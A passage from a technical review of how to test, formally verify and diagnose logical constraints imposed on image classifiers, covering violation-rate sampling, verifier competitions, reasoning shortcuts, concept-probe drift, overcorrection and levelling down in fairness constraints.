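Only photographs that meet the antecedent count towards n. If the rule applies to 2% of photographs, a test on 1,000 random ones gives an n of about 20 and a limit of 14%. To lower the limit to 1%, the expert would need about 15,000 random photographs or 300 that meet the antecedent. Searching for those 300 is usually less work.

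One violation raises the upper limit on the violation rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Two violations in 300 relevant photographs are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

The calculation fails if the photographs are not independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one street are closer to a single observation than to 300. This matters for a dataset such as ROAD-R, which has a huge number of boxes but only 22 videos. A better sample would contain one photograph from each of many streets.

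It also fails if the engineer uses the test to choose between networks. A network with a true violation rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 photographs without a violation. If the engineer tests ten such networks and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The engineer should choose a network on other data and then run this test once.

### Searching for the worst case

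A stability rule covers every image within a distance ε of a photograph, so researchers usually search around each test photograph for violations, using a search like the one used in training, and report the share of photographs where they find none. For an equal-treatment rule, the corresponding measure is the largest gap in scores a search finds between two applicants who should be treated alike.

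If a search finds a violation, the constraint does not hold, but a search that finds none may only have been too weak. The engineer should therefore run the search from several starting points and with more than one loss. If the search uses only the training loss, any flaw in that loss affects both the training and the test.

### Formal verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a region. It takes the network, the region, the rule and a time limit, and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

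Many verifiers start by carrying bounds through the network, as DeepSaDe does. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The rule is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so these bounds allow an output as high as 2, which is too high to prove the rule. The verifier then splits the region at x = 0. On each side, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the output cannot exceed 1 and the rule holds.

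Splitting makes verification slow. Every neuron whose output could be either zero or positive may require another split, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million cases. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven verifiers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, their report on the annual competition for these programs. α,β-CROWN came first. Verifiers earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, got none for no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When verifiers disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if they could reproduce it by running the network. For some counterexamples, the verifier reported a different output from the one the network produced. An engineer should likewise run every counterexample through the program that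 will be used in practice.

A verifier works on any trained network it supports, whether the rule was included in the original training or added later. The most detailed recent results come from networks trained with the rule from the start. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with several logics, then ran the verifier Marabou on them with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

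The networks had two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 channels, followed by one hidden layer and the output layer. GoogLeNet, the network in the quagga experiment, has 64 channels in its first layer alone. Verifying even the smaller networks took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training.

The table shows two of the rules. The clothing rule, with ε = 0.1, requires the correct class of a garment to score at least as high as every footwear class, and the correct class of footwear to score at least as high as every garment class. The digit rule, with ε = 0.2, requires the correct digit to keep the highest score. "Own loss" is a search that uses the loss from training, and "QLL loss" is a search that uses Quantitative Linear Logic. The percentages other than accuracy are the shares of images on which the rule appeared to hold, was proved to hold or remained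 undecided.

| Rule and training | Accuracy | Random images | Search, own loss | Search, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, labels only | 87.4% | 99.9% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothing, DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing, QLL (p = 1) | 84.4% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Digits, labels only | 97.6% | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
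| Digits, Gödel | 97.5% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Digits, DL2 | 97.1% | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |

The Gödel row shows most clearly that testing a network only with its training loss can make a failure look like a success. A search using the Gödel loss, which the network was trained with, found no violation for 94.7% of the digits, while a search using the QLL loss found violations for almost all of them. Fuzzy losses have no gradient once the rule holds, so the first search usually had no direction to follow.

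The stronger search also missed violations. For the clothing network trained on labels alone, it found none around 35.8% of the images, but the verifier's results show that the rule could hold around at most 20.8%, counting both the images where it was proved and those left undecided. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the search covered the whole test set and the verifier covered only a random part of it.

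Images that the verifier can't decide should be counted separately from violations. For the DL2 clothing network, the verifier proved the rule on 31.0% of the images, disproved it on 32.4%, and left 36.6% undecided. The true share of images that satisfy the rule could therefore be anywhere from 31.0% to 67.6%, and a longer time limit would narrow the range.

The clothing network trained on labels alone scored 19.0% in all five training runs, although most other results varied considerably. The rule does not mention trousers or bags, which are two of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, so any network satisfies it on those images. Most likely, trousers and bags made up 19% of the verified images and the network passed on no others. If so, the pass rates on the remaining images, which show other garments and footwear, are 0% for labels only, about 15% for DL2 and about 97% for QLL.

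QLL did less well on harder rules. On the digits, Marabou proved the rule for 46% of the images on average, with large differences between runs, and left 30% undecided. It proved the rule about opposite faces of a die for 10 of the 68 test photographs (14.7%). Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks, datasets and rules are much simpler than those in real applications.

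The size of the region, ε, affects the verified share as much as the logic does. When Flinkow and colleagues halved ε for the clothing rule, the verified share rose from 31.0% to 85.6% with DL2 and from 19.0% to 54.0% with training on labels only. Any report of a verified share therefore needs to state the ε used.

Each of these proofs covers only the region around one test photograph, so the percentage is still an estimate from a sample, and a new photograph needs its own proof. For a rule about tabular data, a single proof may cover every case of interest. For example, a proof of the lender's cap on risk scores would cover every possible applicant to whom the cap applies.

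The street rule has no such region, because no set of limits on pixel values describes "a building under an open sky". An engineer could attach the building and sky probes to the network and use a verifier to check every image that activates both, but some of those images would be meaningless patterns, and the verifier would probably return one of them as a counterexample. The best available evidence that the network follows this rule is the conditional violation rate on new photographs of streets.

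## Constraints satisfied for the wrong reason

A network can stop breaking a rule without making the change the expert wanted. It may stop detecting the condition in the rule's "if" part, so that the rule hardly ever applies. Li and colleagues call this shortcut satisfaction. The network's concepts may also change meaning, so that the rule is satisfied even though "stripe" no longer means stripes. Violation counts can be very low in either case.

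### Pressure on the antecedent

The degree of truth 1 − a + ab rises by 1 − b per unit when the antecedent a falls, and by a per unit when the consequent b rises. The push to make the antecedent false is therefore the stronger one whenever 1 − b is greater than a, which is the same as

a + b < 1

If both scores come from sigmoids, the pushes on the sigmoids' inputs are a(1 − a)(1 − b) for the antecedent and ab(1 − b) for the consequent. The two pushes are still equal when a + b = 1, but the imbalance elsewhere can be much larger. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the push on the antecedent is 1.9 times the push on the consequent at the scores and 10 times at the inputs. At the start of a correction, b is normally low because the network is breaking the rule.

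The rule about striped equids has three conditions in its antecedent. Its degree of truth is

1 − equid × stripe × (1 − bw) × zebra

so training has to make the product smaller. At the inputs, the push on each factor is proportional to its distance from 1, which means that the least certain factor gets the strongest push. Suppose a quagga has the following scores:

| Factor | Value | Relative push |
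|---|---|---|
| Equid | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Not black and white | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training would then push the black-and-white reading up eight times as hard as it pushed the zebra score down.

In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, the quagga's value of 0.97 after retraining covers only "equid and striped". The paper gives no colour reading for the retrained network, and colour may well be the condition most exposed to this pressure. If the satisfaction level of 0.94 covers other pictures too, a shift in their colour readings could explain part of the improvement.

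The pressure has an effect only if the gradient can reach the probes or the layers that feed them. Reading the concepts from a frozen copy of the original network blocks the gradient, as does taking the antecedent from labels or metadata. Otherwise, little prevents the concepts from changing, because the ordinary loss has no term for stripes or colour. Using a different implication only partly solves the problem. Product logic's b/a has a larger gradient for the consequent than for the antecedent while b is below a, but the gradient disappears as soon as b reaches a.

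### The unlabelled 6

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST. They removed the labels from all training images of the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned by 180 degrees. The network could learn 9s from their labels, recognise upside-down 6s as 9s, and then use the rule to learn 6s.

| Training | Accuracy, all digits | 6s whose rotated image is not a 9 | 6s classified as 6 |
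|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

About a tenth of the test digits are 6s, so DL2's network classified nearly all the other digits correctly and every 6 wrongly. The rule held for 91.3% of the 6s, but only because the rotated image did not count as a 9. For the other 8.7%, the rotated image did count as a 9 and the network always broke the rule, so the conditional violation rate was 100%.

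The gradients suggest why. No labelled image is a 6, so the ordinary loss drives the "6" score close to 0. Suppose that for some image the "6" score, b, is 0.001, and the "9" score of the rotated image, a, is 0.9. With targets of 0 and 1, DL2 has the same gradients as 1 − a + ab. At the softmax inputs, the gradient for the antecedent (the "9" score) is then (1 − a)/b = 100 times as large as the gradient for the consequent (the "6" score), so training lowers the "9" score long before it raises the "6" score.

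### Dual variables

Li and colleagues replace DL2's product with a weighted sum. Its weights, the dual variables, change during training.

1. The program rewrites the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and computes a cost for each part, S₁ and S₂. A part that holds has a cost of 0.
2. It gives the two parts weights τ₁ and τ₂, which start out equal and must add up to 1. The cost of the "or" is τ₁S₁ + τ₂S₂.
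3. A gradient step changes the network to lower the ordinary loss and the logical loss together.
4. Another step changes τ₁ and τ₂ to lower the cost of the "or", which moves weight to the cheaper part. If S₁ is 0.8 and S₂ is 0.3, a step of size 0.2 changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.55. For an "and", the program raises the cost instead, so the weight moves to the part furthest from being satisfied.
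5. The program sets a number δ², which takes the place of the constraint weight λ, to the batch's average cost, but never below 0.01. The logical loss contains the squared cost divided by 2δ². The multiplier 1/(2δ²) therefore rises from 0.5 at an average cost of 1 to 50 at the lower limit, and small remaining violations still influence training.
6. The process repeats with the next batch.

In the digit experiment, the weights moved towards "the image is a 6", and accuracy reached 98.8%, about as high as with all the labels. But these steps don't identify which part of the rule is meant to be satisfied. If S₁ had been the lower cost, the weights would have moved towards the shortcut. The labelled 9s may have prevented this by keeping the "9" score high for rotated 6s. But the share of 6s whose rotated image did not count as a 9 still rose from 27.4% to 49.7%, so training probably still pushed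 the antecedent towards being false to some extent.

The success of Li and colleagues' method also depends on the training conditions. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested it on a similar task with 10,000 training samples and 5 epochs instead of the original 60. The method classified none of the 6s correctly, and the antecedent was false for 96.9% of them. Five epochs may be too few for the weights to settle.

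Of the seven logical methods that Takemura and Inoue compared, only two learned to recognise most 6s. DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. Takemura and Inoue's own method, MatLP, which encodes the rules as a matrix, recognised 92.3%. When they hid the 9s instead, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% and MatLP 65.6%. They attribute MatLP's results partly to its separate output for each logical statement. NeurASP, another of the seven, also has this feature but recognised none of the missing digits, so they conclude the feature is not enough by itself.

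A simpler remedy is to classify the rotated images with a frozen copy of the network trained on labels alone. In Li and colleagues' test, that network classified 72.6% of the rotated 6s as 9s. With those classifications fixed, training could satisfy the rule only by raising the "6" score. Neither study compares its method with this remedy.

Li and colleagues also tested dual variables on three other tasks:

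| Task and rule | Measure | Labels only | DL2 | Dual variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formulas: no two operators side by side | Accuracy | 57.4% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| | Rule satisfied | 64.0% | 57.5% | 82.4% |
| Shortest distances in a network of 15 points: equal in both directions, and never longer than a detour | Mean squared error | 8.90 | 14.21 | 7.09 |
| | Rule satisfied | 43.9% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
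| CIFAR-100 with ResNet50: each group of related classes has a combined score of 0 or 1 | Accuracy | 46.6% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | Rule satisfied | 48.5% | 78.4% | 87.2% |

The formula results come from training with 2% of the data labelled and another 80% unlabelled. With 5% labelled and 20% unlabelled, the accuracy advantage over DL2 almost disappeared (79.5% against 79.3%), although the rule still held more often. On CIFAR-100, the network trained on labels alone used a different optimiser and none of the 30,000 unlabelled images, so DL2 is the fairer comparison. Each epoch took slightly longer, at 27.0 seconds instead of 26.4. None of these rules has an "if" part that training could make false, so only the digit experiment directly tests the remedy for false antecedents.

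### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can also satisfy a rule while attaching its concepts to the wrong things. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They study systems in which a network detects concepts in an image and logic infers the label from them. The training data usually includes the label but not the concepts, so training does not check whether the network detects the concepts correctly.

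They illustrate the problem with handwritten sums. Suppose the training set has only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network classifies each digit separately. Two ways of doing so are:

| Image | Intended concept | Alternative concept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum for the images 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
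| Sum for the images 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Both assignments fit the training data perfectly, as do 58 others, because ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5. The mistake shows only with a new combination, such as a 4 and a 2, for which the alternative gives 7 instead of 6.

In Marconato and colleagues' driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two concepts always gives the same answer as one that does not, even if the training images cover every combination. But it may give the wrong reason for stopping, such as a red light when a pedestrian is crossing. If an ambulance uses the same network with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may mistake people in the road for a red light and drive on.

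The rules in a correction can have the same weakness. In building(x) ∧ sky(x) ∧ ¬sand(x) → ¬desert(x), "building" and "sky" are interchangeable. If retraining swapped the outputs of their probes, the formula's degree of truth would not change for any photograph. A correction usually starts with probes trained on labelled pictures, so a complete swap is unlikely, but the formula does not prevent smaller changes in what each probe detects.

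### Conditions for reasoning shortcuts

According to Marconato and colleagues, the risk that a network satisfies the constraints for the wrong reason depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions that the network can learn and the loss. They show that if two different combinations of concepts give the same label under the rules, a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labels perfectly while using the wrong concepts, even with unlimited data.

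Restricting the network can help. In the sum example, the network has to classify each digit without seeing the other, so adding the examples 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6 leaves only the intended assignment. A network that processed both images together could still interpret 2 + 2 as 3 + 1.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. It proves that a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two concepts never turns one valid assignment into another. This condition is not sufficient, because a longer cycle of changes may still satisfy the rules. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, suppose the labels record only which of two hand signs wins. Swapping "rock" and "paper" gives wrong results, since rock would beat paper. But if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors become rock, every result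 stays the same. An expert who checks the rules only for interchangeable pairs would miss this shortcut.

### Remedies

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and a few labels may be enough when the rules determine the rest. In the example with two sums, labelling the 2s fixes the 3s as well, which reduces the 60 possible assignments to ten. Labelling the 4s leaves only the right one. Labelling every concept in a large dataset takes a lot of work, so *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, representative points for each concept, which need only a few labels. It reports very good results even on difficult tests from rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. Its argument that prototypes greatly reduce the number of shortcuts depends on inputs forming clusters in the network's internal representation. Concepts that overlap there, such as brown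 stripes and shadows, may need more labels.

Adding tasks can break a symmetry without concept labels. For example, the driving network would have to distinguish red lights from pedestrians if it also trained on emergencies in which the two require different actions. Takemura and Inoue tested this approach on MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4 and starts with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The table shows the share of single digits that each method classified correctly as the researchers added more sums.

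| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Three assignments fit the first four sums. All three get 0 and 1 right, but the two unintended ones get 2, 3 and 4 wrong. About 41% of the test digits are 0s and 1s, so a score of 41.1% is what a reasoning shortcut should produce. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules out both unintended assignments, and NeurASP then classified almost every digit correctly.

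The other scores probably have a different cause. Any network that satisfied the four sums would score at least 41%, so Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss more likely failed to fit the sums at all. A network that labelled every digit 0, for example, would score 19.1% but get the sum 0 + 1 wrong. Takemura and Inoue instead describe the two methods as satisfying the constraints with incorrect concepts. Extra tasks can rule out wrong concepts, but they don't ensure that training finds the right ones.

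When neither labels nor tasks settle the meaning of a concept, the system should at least be uncertain about it. One of the methods Marconato and colleagues list for this is an ensemble, in which an engineer trains several networks and compares their concepts. On the four-sum task, networks with different assignments would agree about 0 and 1 and disagree about 2, 3 and 4, so the engineer would know which digits to label. If all the networks learn the same shortcut, the engineer gets no warning. It's also possible that none of them learns the right concepts. NeurASP's score of 41.1% is an average over ten runs, and a single run with the intended assignment would have raised it to about 47%, so probably none of the ten learned it.

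### Querying by a person

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes another safeguard, in which a person queries the network in logic, compares its concepts with human ones and adds constraints. The article argues that this can be expected to reduce the risk of reasoning shortcuts, but does not test the claim. Whether it holds depends on the kind of query.

A query about one picture can work well because the user will notice if the stripe probe gives 0.1 for an animal with obvious stripes. The quagga's 0.97 came from such a query.

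A query about a whole dataset is much less reliable, because the user sees only a satisfaction level computed from the probes' own readings. Suppose an expert collects 100 photographs of brown striped equids and queries the network before and after retraining:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs on which the probes detect the antecedent | 90 | 20 |
| Of those, classified as zebras | 77 | 4 |
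| Zebras among all 100 photographs | 85 | 70 |

According to the probes, violations have fallen from 77 to 4, and the conditional violation rate from 86% to 20%. But all 100 animals meet the antecedent, so the actual rate has fallen only from 85% to 70%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from faulty probe readings. Rechecking the constraint would not reveal this, because the check relies on the same readings.

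Interchangeable concepts are harder still to detect. If the "equid" and "stripe" readings were swapped, every formula that uses them only in the conjunction "equid and striped" would keep its value, and so would the reading for a quagga, which has both properties. Instead of relying on satisfaction levels, the user would have to query each concept separately on pictures that show only one of them, such as a donkey and a striped shirt.

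### Checks after retraining

The first check is how often the antecedent is true before and after retraining, on the same photographs. The engineer should count each condition separately, because a drop in "not black and white" can go unnoticed when many photographs fail the rule's other conditions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the share of 6s whose rotated image counted as a 9 was 72.6% with labels alone and 8.7% with DL2, so this check would have exposed the shortcut. A drop doesn't prove that the correction failed, since the share also fell to 50.3% with dual variables, and the network trained that way did learn the 6. The engineer therefore also needs to count how often the consequent is true on photographs that people have confirmed meet the antecedent.

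Measuring concept accuracy requires labelled pictures that were not used to train the probes or the network. They should include each concept without the others, such as buildings under a covered sky and open sky without buildings. Overall accuracy can hide errors between two concepts that usually occur together, so the results should show which concepts the network confuses. For the street rule, 50 pictures of each combination would reveal a large shift, but not a change of a few percentage points.

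If retraining has changed the layers below a probe, the engineer should also fit a new probe to the retrained network's activations, using the original labelled pictures, and compare the two probes on fresh pictures.

| Old probe on the new activations | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The layer represents the concept much as before |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The concept is still detectable, but its representation has shifted |
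| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Retraining has removed much of the information about the concept |

In the middle case, the engineer should recompute the rule with the refitted probe. If the rule's satisfaction level falls from 0.94 to 0.50, most of the apparent correction came from the old probe's errors. Refitting a probe to the original network on several random samples of pictures shows how much the probe's accuracy varies when the network hasn't been retrained.

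A refitted probe has the same weaknesses as any other concept probe, so human labels should still determine whether the rule applies to a picture.

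## Overcorrection and newly introduced errors

Retraining can correct the network's answer for quaggas but make it worse at recognising zebras. Overcorrection is any change in behaviour beyond the cases the expert objected to. A newly introduced error is an input that the network classified correctly before retraining and wrongly after it. Overcorrection often produces new errors, but it can also move a photograph from one wrong class to another. Some new errors come from the extra training itself and would have appeared even without a rule.

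### Causes of overcorrection

Suppose someone photographs a zebra at sunset and the light turns its white stripes orange. The probes give 0.95 for "equid", 0.90 for "striped" and 0.20 for "black and white". After the network learns the rule that a striped equid is not a zebra if it is not black and white, its zebra score for this photograph falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The rule's degree of truth rises from 0.35 to 0.93, so the satisfaction level increases even though the network no longer recognizes the zebra.

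Whether the rule or the probe is at fault depends on what the expert meant by "black and white". If the predicate describes colours in the photograph, the probe is right and the rule is too broad. If it describes the animal's coat, the probe is wrong because it responds to the colour of the light instead of the coat.

The constraint weight λ determines whether such a mistake outweighs the photograph's label. With a zebra score of z, the ordinary loss is −log z and the logical loss is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × z, or 0.684z. The total −log z + 0.684λz is lowest at

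z = 1 / (0.684λ)

or at z = 1 if this formula gives more than 1. With λ = 1, the label therefore prevails and the best score is 1. With λ = 10, the best score is 0.15, and the network learns to reject a zebra that its training data labels correctly.

Retraining can also affect classes that do not appear in the rule. A tiger is not an equid, so it satisfies the rule whatever its zebra score. But if retraining weakens the network's response to stripes in a layer that all classes share, the tiger score may fall too.

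| Cause | Typical new error | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is too broad | A zebra foal with brown stripes | People agree that the photograph meets the antecedent, but the old answer was right | Narrow the antecedent or add an exception |
| A predicate is wrong | A zebra in orange light | People and the probe disagree about a condition | Retrain the probe with such photographs |
| λ is too high | Labelled zebras in the training data | The error disappears at a lower λ, while quaggas stay corrected | Lower λ |
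| Classes share features | A tiger | Neither people nor the probes find the antecedent true | Add labelled tigers, or let fewer layers change |

A control run with the same starting weights, data and number of steps, but with λ set to 0, helps to separate these causes from the effects of retraining in general. If about as many previously correct tiger images become misclassified in this run, the rule is probably not responsible.

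### Suppressing a cue that the network needs

Banning one concept can damage another if the network represents them similarly. The clearest measurements come from methods that edit a network's activations while it runs, without retraining it. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a horse detector that relies on the hurdles in showjumping pictures. Suppressing "hurdle" may also suppress "stripes", which the network needs to tell zebras from horses.

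The correction method P-ClArC represents an unwanted feature as a direction in one layer's activations. For every image, it replaces the value along that direction with the average value for images without the feature. This can do harm because the value also varies among images without the feature. In a network trained on photographs of skin lesions, the direction for "reflection" also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

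Bareeva and colleagues compared suppressing a feature for every image with suppressing it only when a detector finds it in the image and the network predicts a class linked to it. They corrected for reflections, sticking plasters and marks from skin pens. The table gives accuracy on images without any of these features and on a test set where they added a reflection to every image.

| Network | Clean images: original | Suppressed everywhere | Conditional | Added reflection: original | Suppressed everywhere | Conditional |
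|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Suppression everywhere reduced performance on clean images by 16 to 34 points. The conditional version avoided nearly all of that loss, but on VGG16 it also lost most of the benefit. A condition, like the antecedent of a logical rule, protects other images only by leaving them unchanged, so when it misses an image that needs correction, the fault remains.

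The damage grows with the number of features suppressed. In a test with ten classes of computer-generated birds, suppressing ten background objects lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The conditional version kept accuracy at 93.3%.

Correlations in the training data can cause this overlap between concepts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people in a face dataset and to 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The direction they found for "timestamp" partly detected the box and other concepts as well. Suppressing this direction helped only slightly on photographs with timestamps and clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. When they adjusted the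 directions to be perpendicular to one another, the corrected network did well on both kinds of photograph.

That adjustment can also go too far. Erogullari and colleagues set its strength with a penalty weight and tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. At weights between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the directions became perpendicular and still detected their concepts. At much larger weights, they detected their concepts far less well.

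Removing a concept that a class depends on can introduce errors, even if the concept's direction is perfectly separate from those of other concepts. The NeSyBiCor paper warns against banning concepts that are essential to a class.

### When another shortcut takes over

Suppressing one unwanted cue can also expose the network's reliance on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, and both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

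Each gap in the table is the difference between accuracy on one group of test images and the average accuracy across all groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It needs labels for the cue it is meant to correct.

| Training | Cues labelled | Expected accuracy | Gap, misleading background | Gap, misleading object | Gap, both misleading |
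|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Correcting only for the background more than doubled the gap for misleading objects, although expected accuracy fell by less than two points. The other three methods that used labels for only one cue also widened the gap for the other cue. Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and combines the layers' predictions. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone must know which cues to edit.

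The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and that adding one to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. After they retrained the last layer with altered textures or backgrounds, adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the difference is three photographs. The watermark's effect across all classes hardly changed.

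A wider gap does not prove that the network relies more on the remaining cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows why with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the right class. Suppose the car itself contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. The network is right if the total is positive.

| Test image | Original total | Total without the background |
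|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleading | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Misleading background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Misleading object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both misleading | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The object has the same weight in both columns. The background used to outweigh the object when the object was the only misleading cue. That accidental benefit is gone, but the lowest total has still risen from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as the network learns to ignore more cues, although other groups can become less accurate.

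The same thing happened with a ResNet-50 classifying photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Training it to ignore the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst-performing group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the network learned to ignore the background, to 85.8% when it learned to ignore the watermark, and to 98.2% when it learned to ignore both.

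Alavi also tested faulty edits by replacing the bird in 5% of the edited images with one of the other class, without changing the label. When the training covered only the background, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A ban on using the sky also depends on edited copies, so an expert should check a sample of them for changes to anything besides the sky. Alavi is the sole author and discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

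Testing whether the corrected street classifier has switched from the sky to another shortcut requires photographs with each combination of the sky and other likely cues, such as pale ground or an empty road. Testing only on photographs with open skies could miss new errors on pale ground.

### Levelling down

An equal-treatment constraint can overcorrect by making some people worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a cancer-screening program that detects a smaller share of cancers (lower recall) in Black patients than in white patients. The numbers below are also invented and assume 100 cancers in each group.

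| Program | Detected, white patients | Detected, Black patients | Gap | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Flags more borderline cases among Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Also flags fewer among white patients | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Performs worse for everyone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

The second row is an improvement. The next change closes the remaining gap only because the classifier misses ten more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits. The last two rows both satisfy a rule that requires only equal recall, so the rule cannot distinguish them.

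Levelling down naturally results from requiring equality with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Changing the predictions the program is least sure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Raising the disadvantaged group to 90 would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right. Similarly, the gradient of a logical loss on the gap between two scores lowers the higher score as strongly as it raises the lower one.

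Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In the results they show, the disadvantaged group did better and the advantaged group did worse. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced average recall for every group. None of the methods in that study used held-out data to measure error rates, so much of the apparent gain in equality may have come from a general drop in performance.

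Correction can cause only a small loss in AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026), the proposed method lowered AUC by 0.007 and achieved the strongest worst-group parity, while one existing method lowered AUC by 0.061. However, raising the fairness weights improved parity but lowered AUC. An average AUC also does not show which group's AUC fell.

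Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for every group instead of equality. *OxEnsemble* (2025) makes the same case for medical imaging, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal. But a minimum recall of 80% would still allow the program to reduce white patients' recall from 90% to 80%. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that criteria based on a threshold or on the worst-off group can also level down. It adds that "levelling up" is incomplete without specifying which rate must stay above the minimum.

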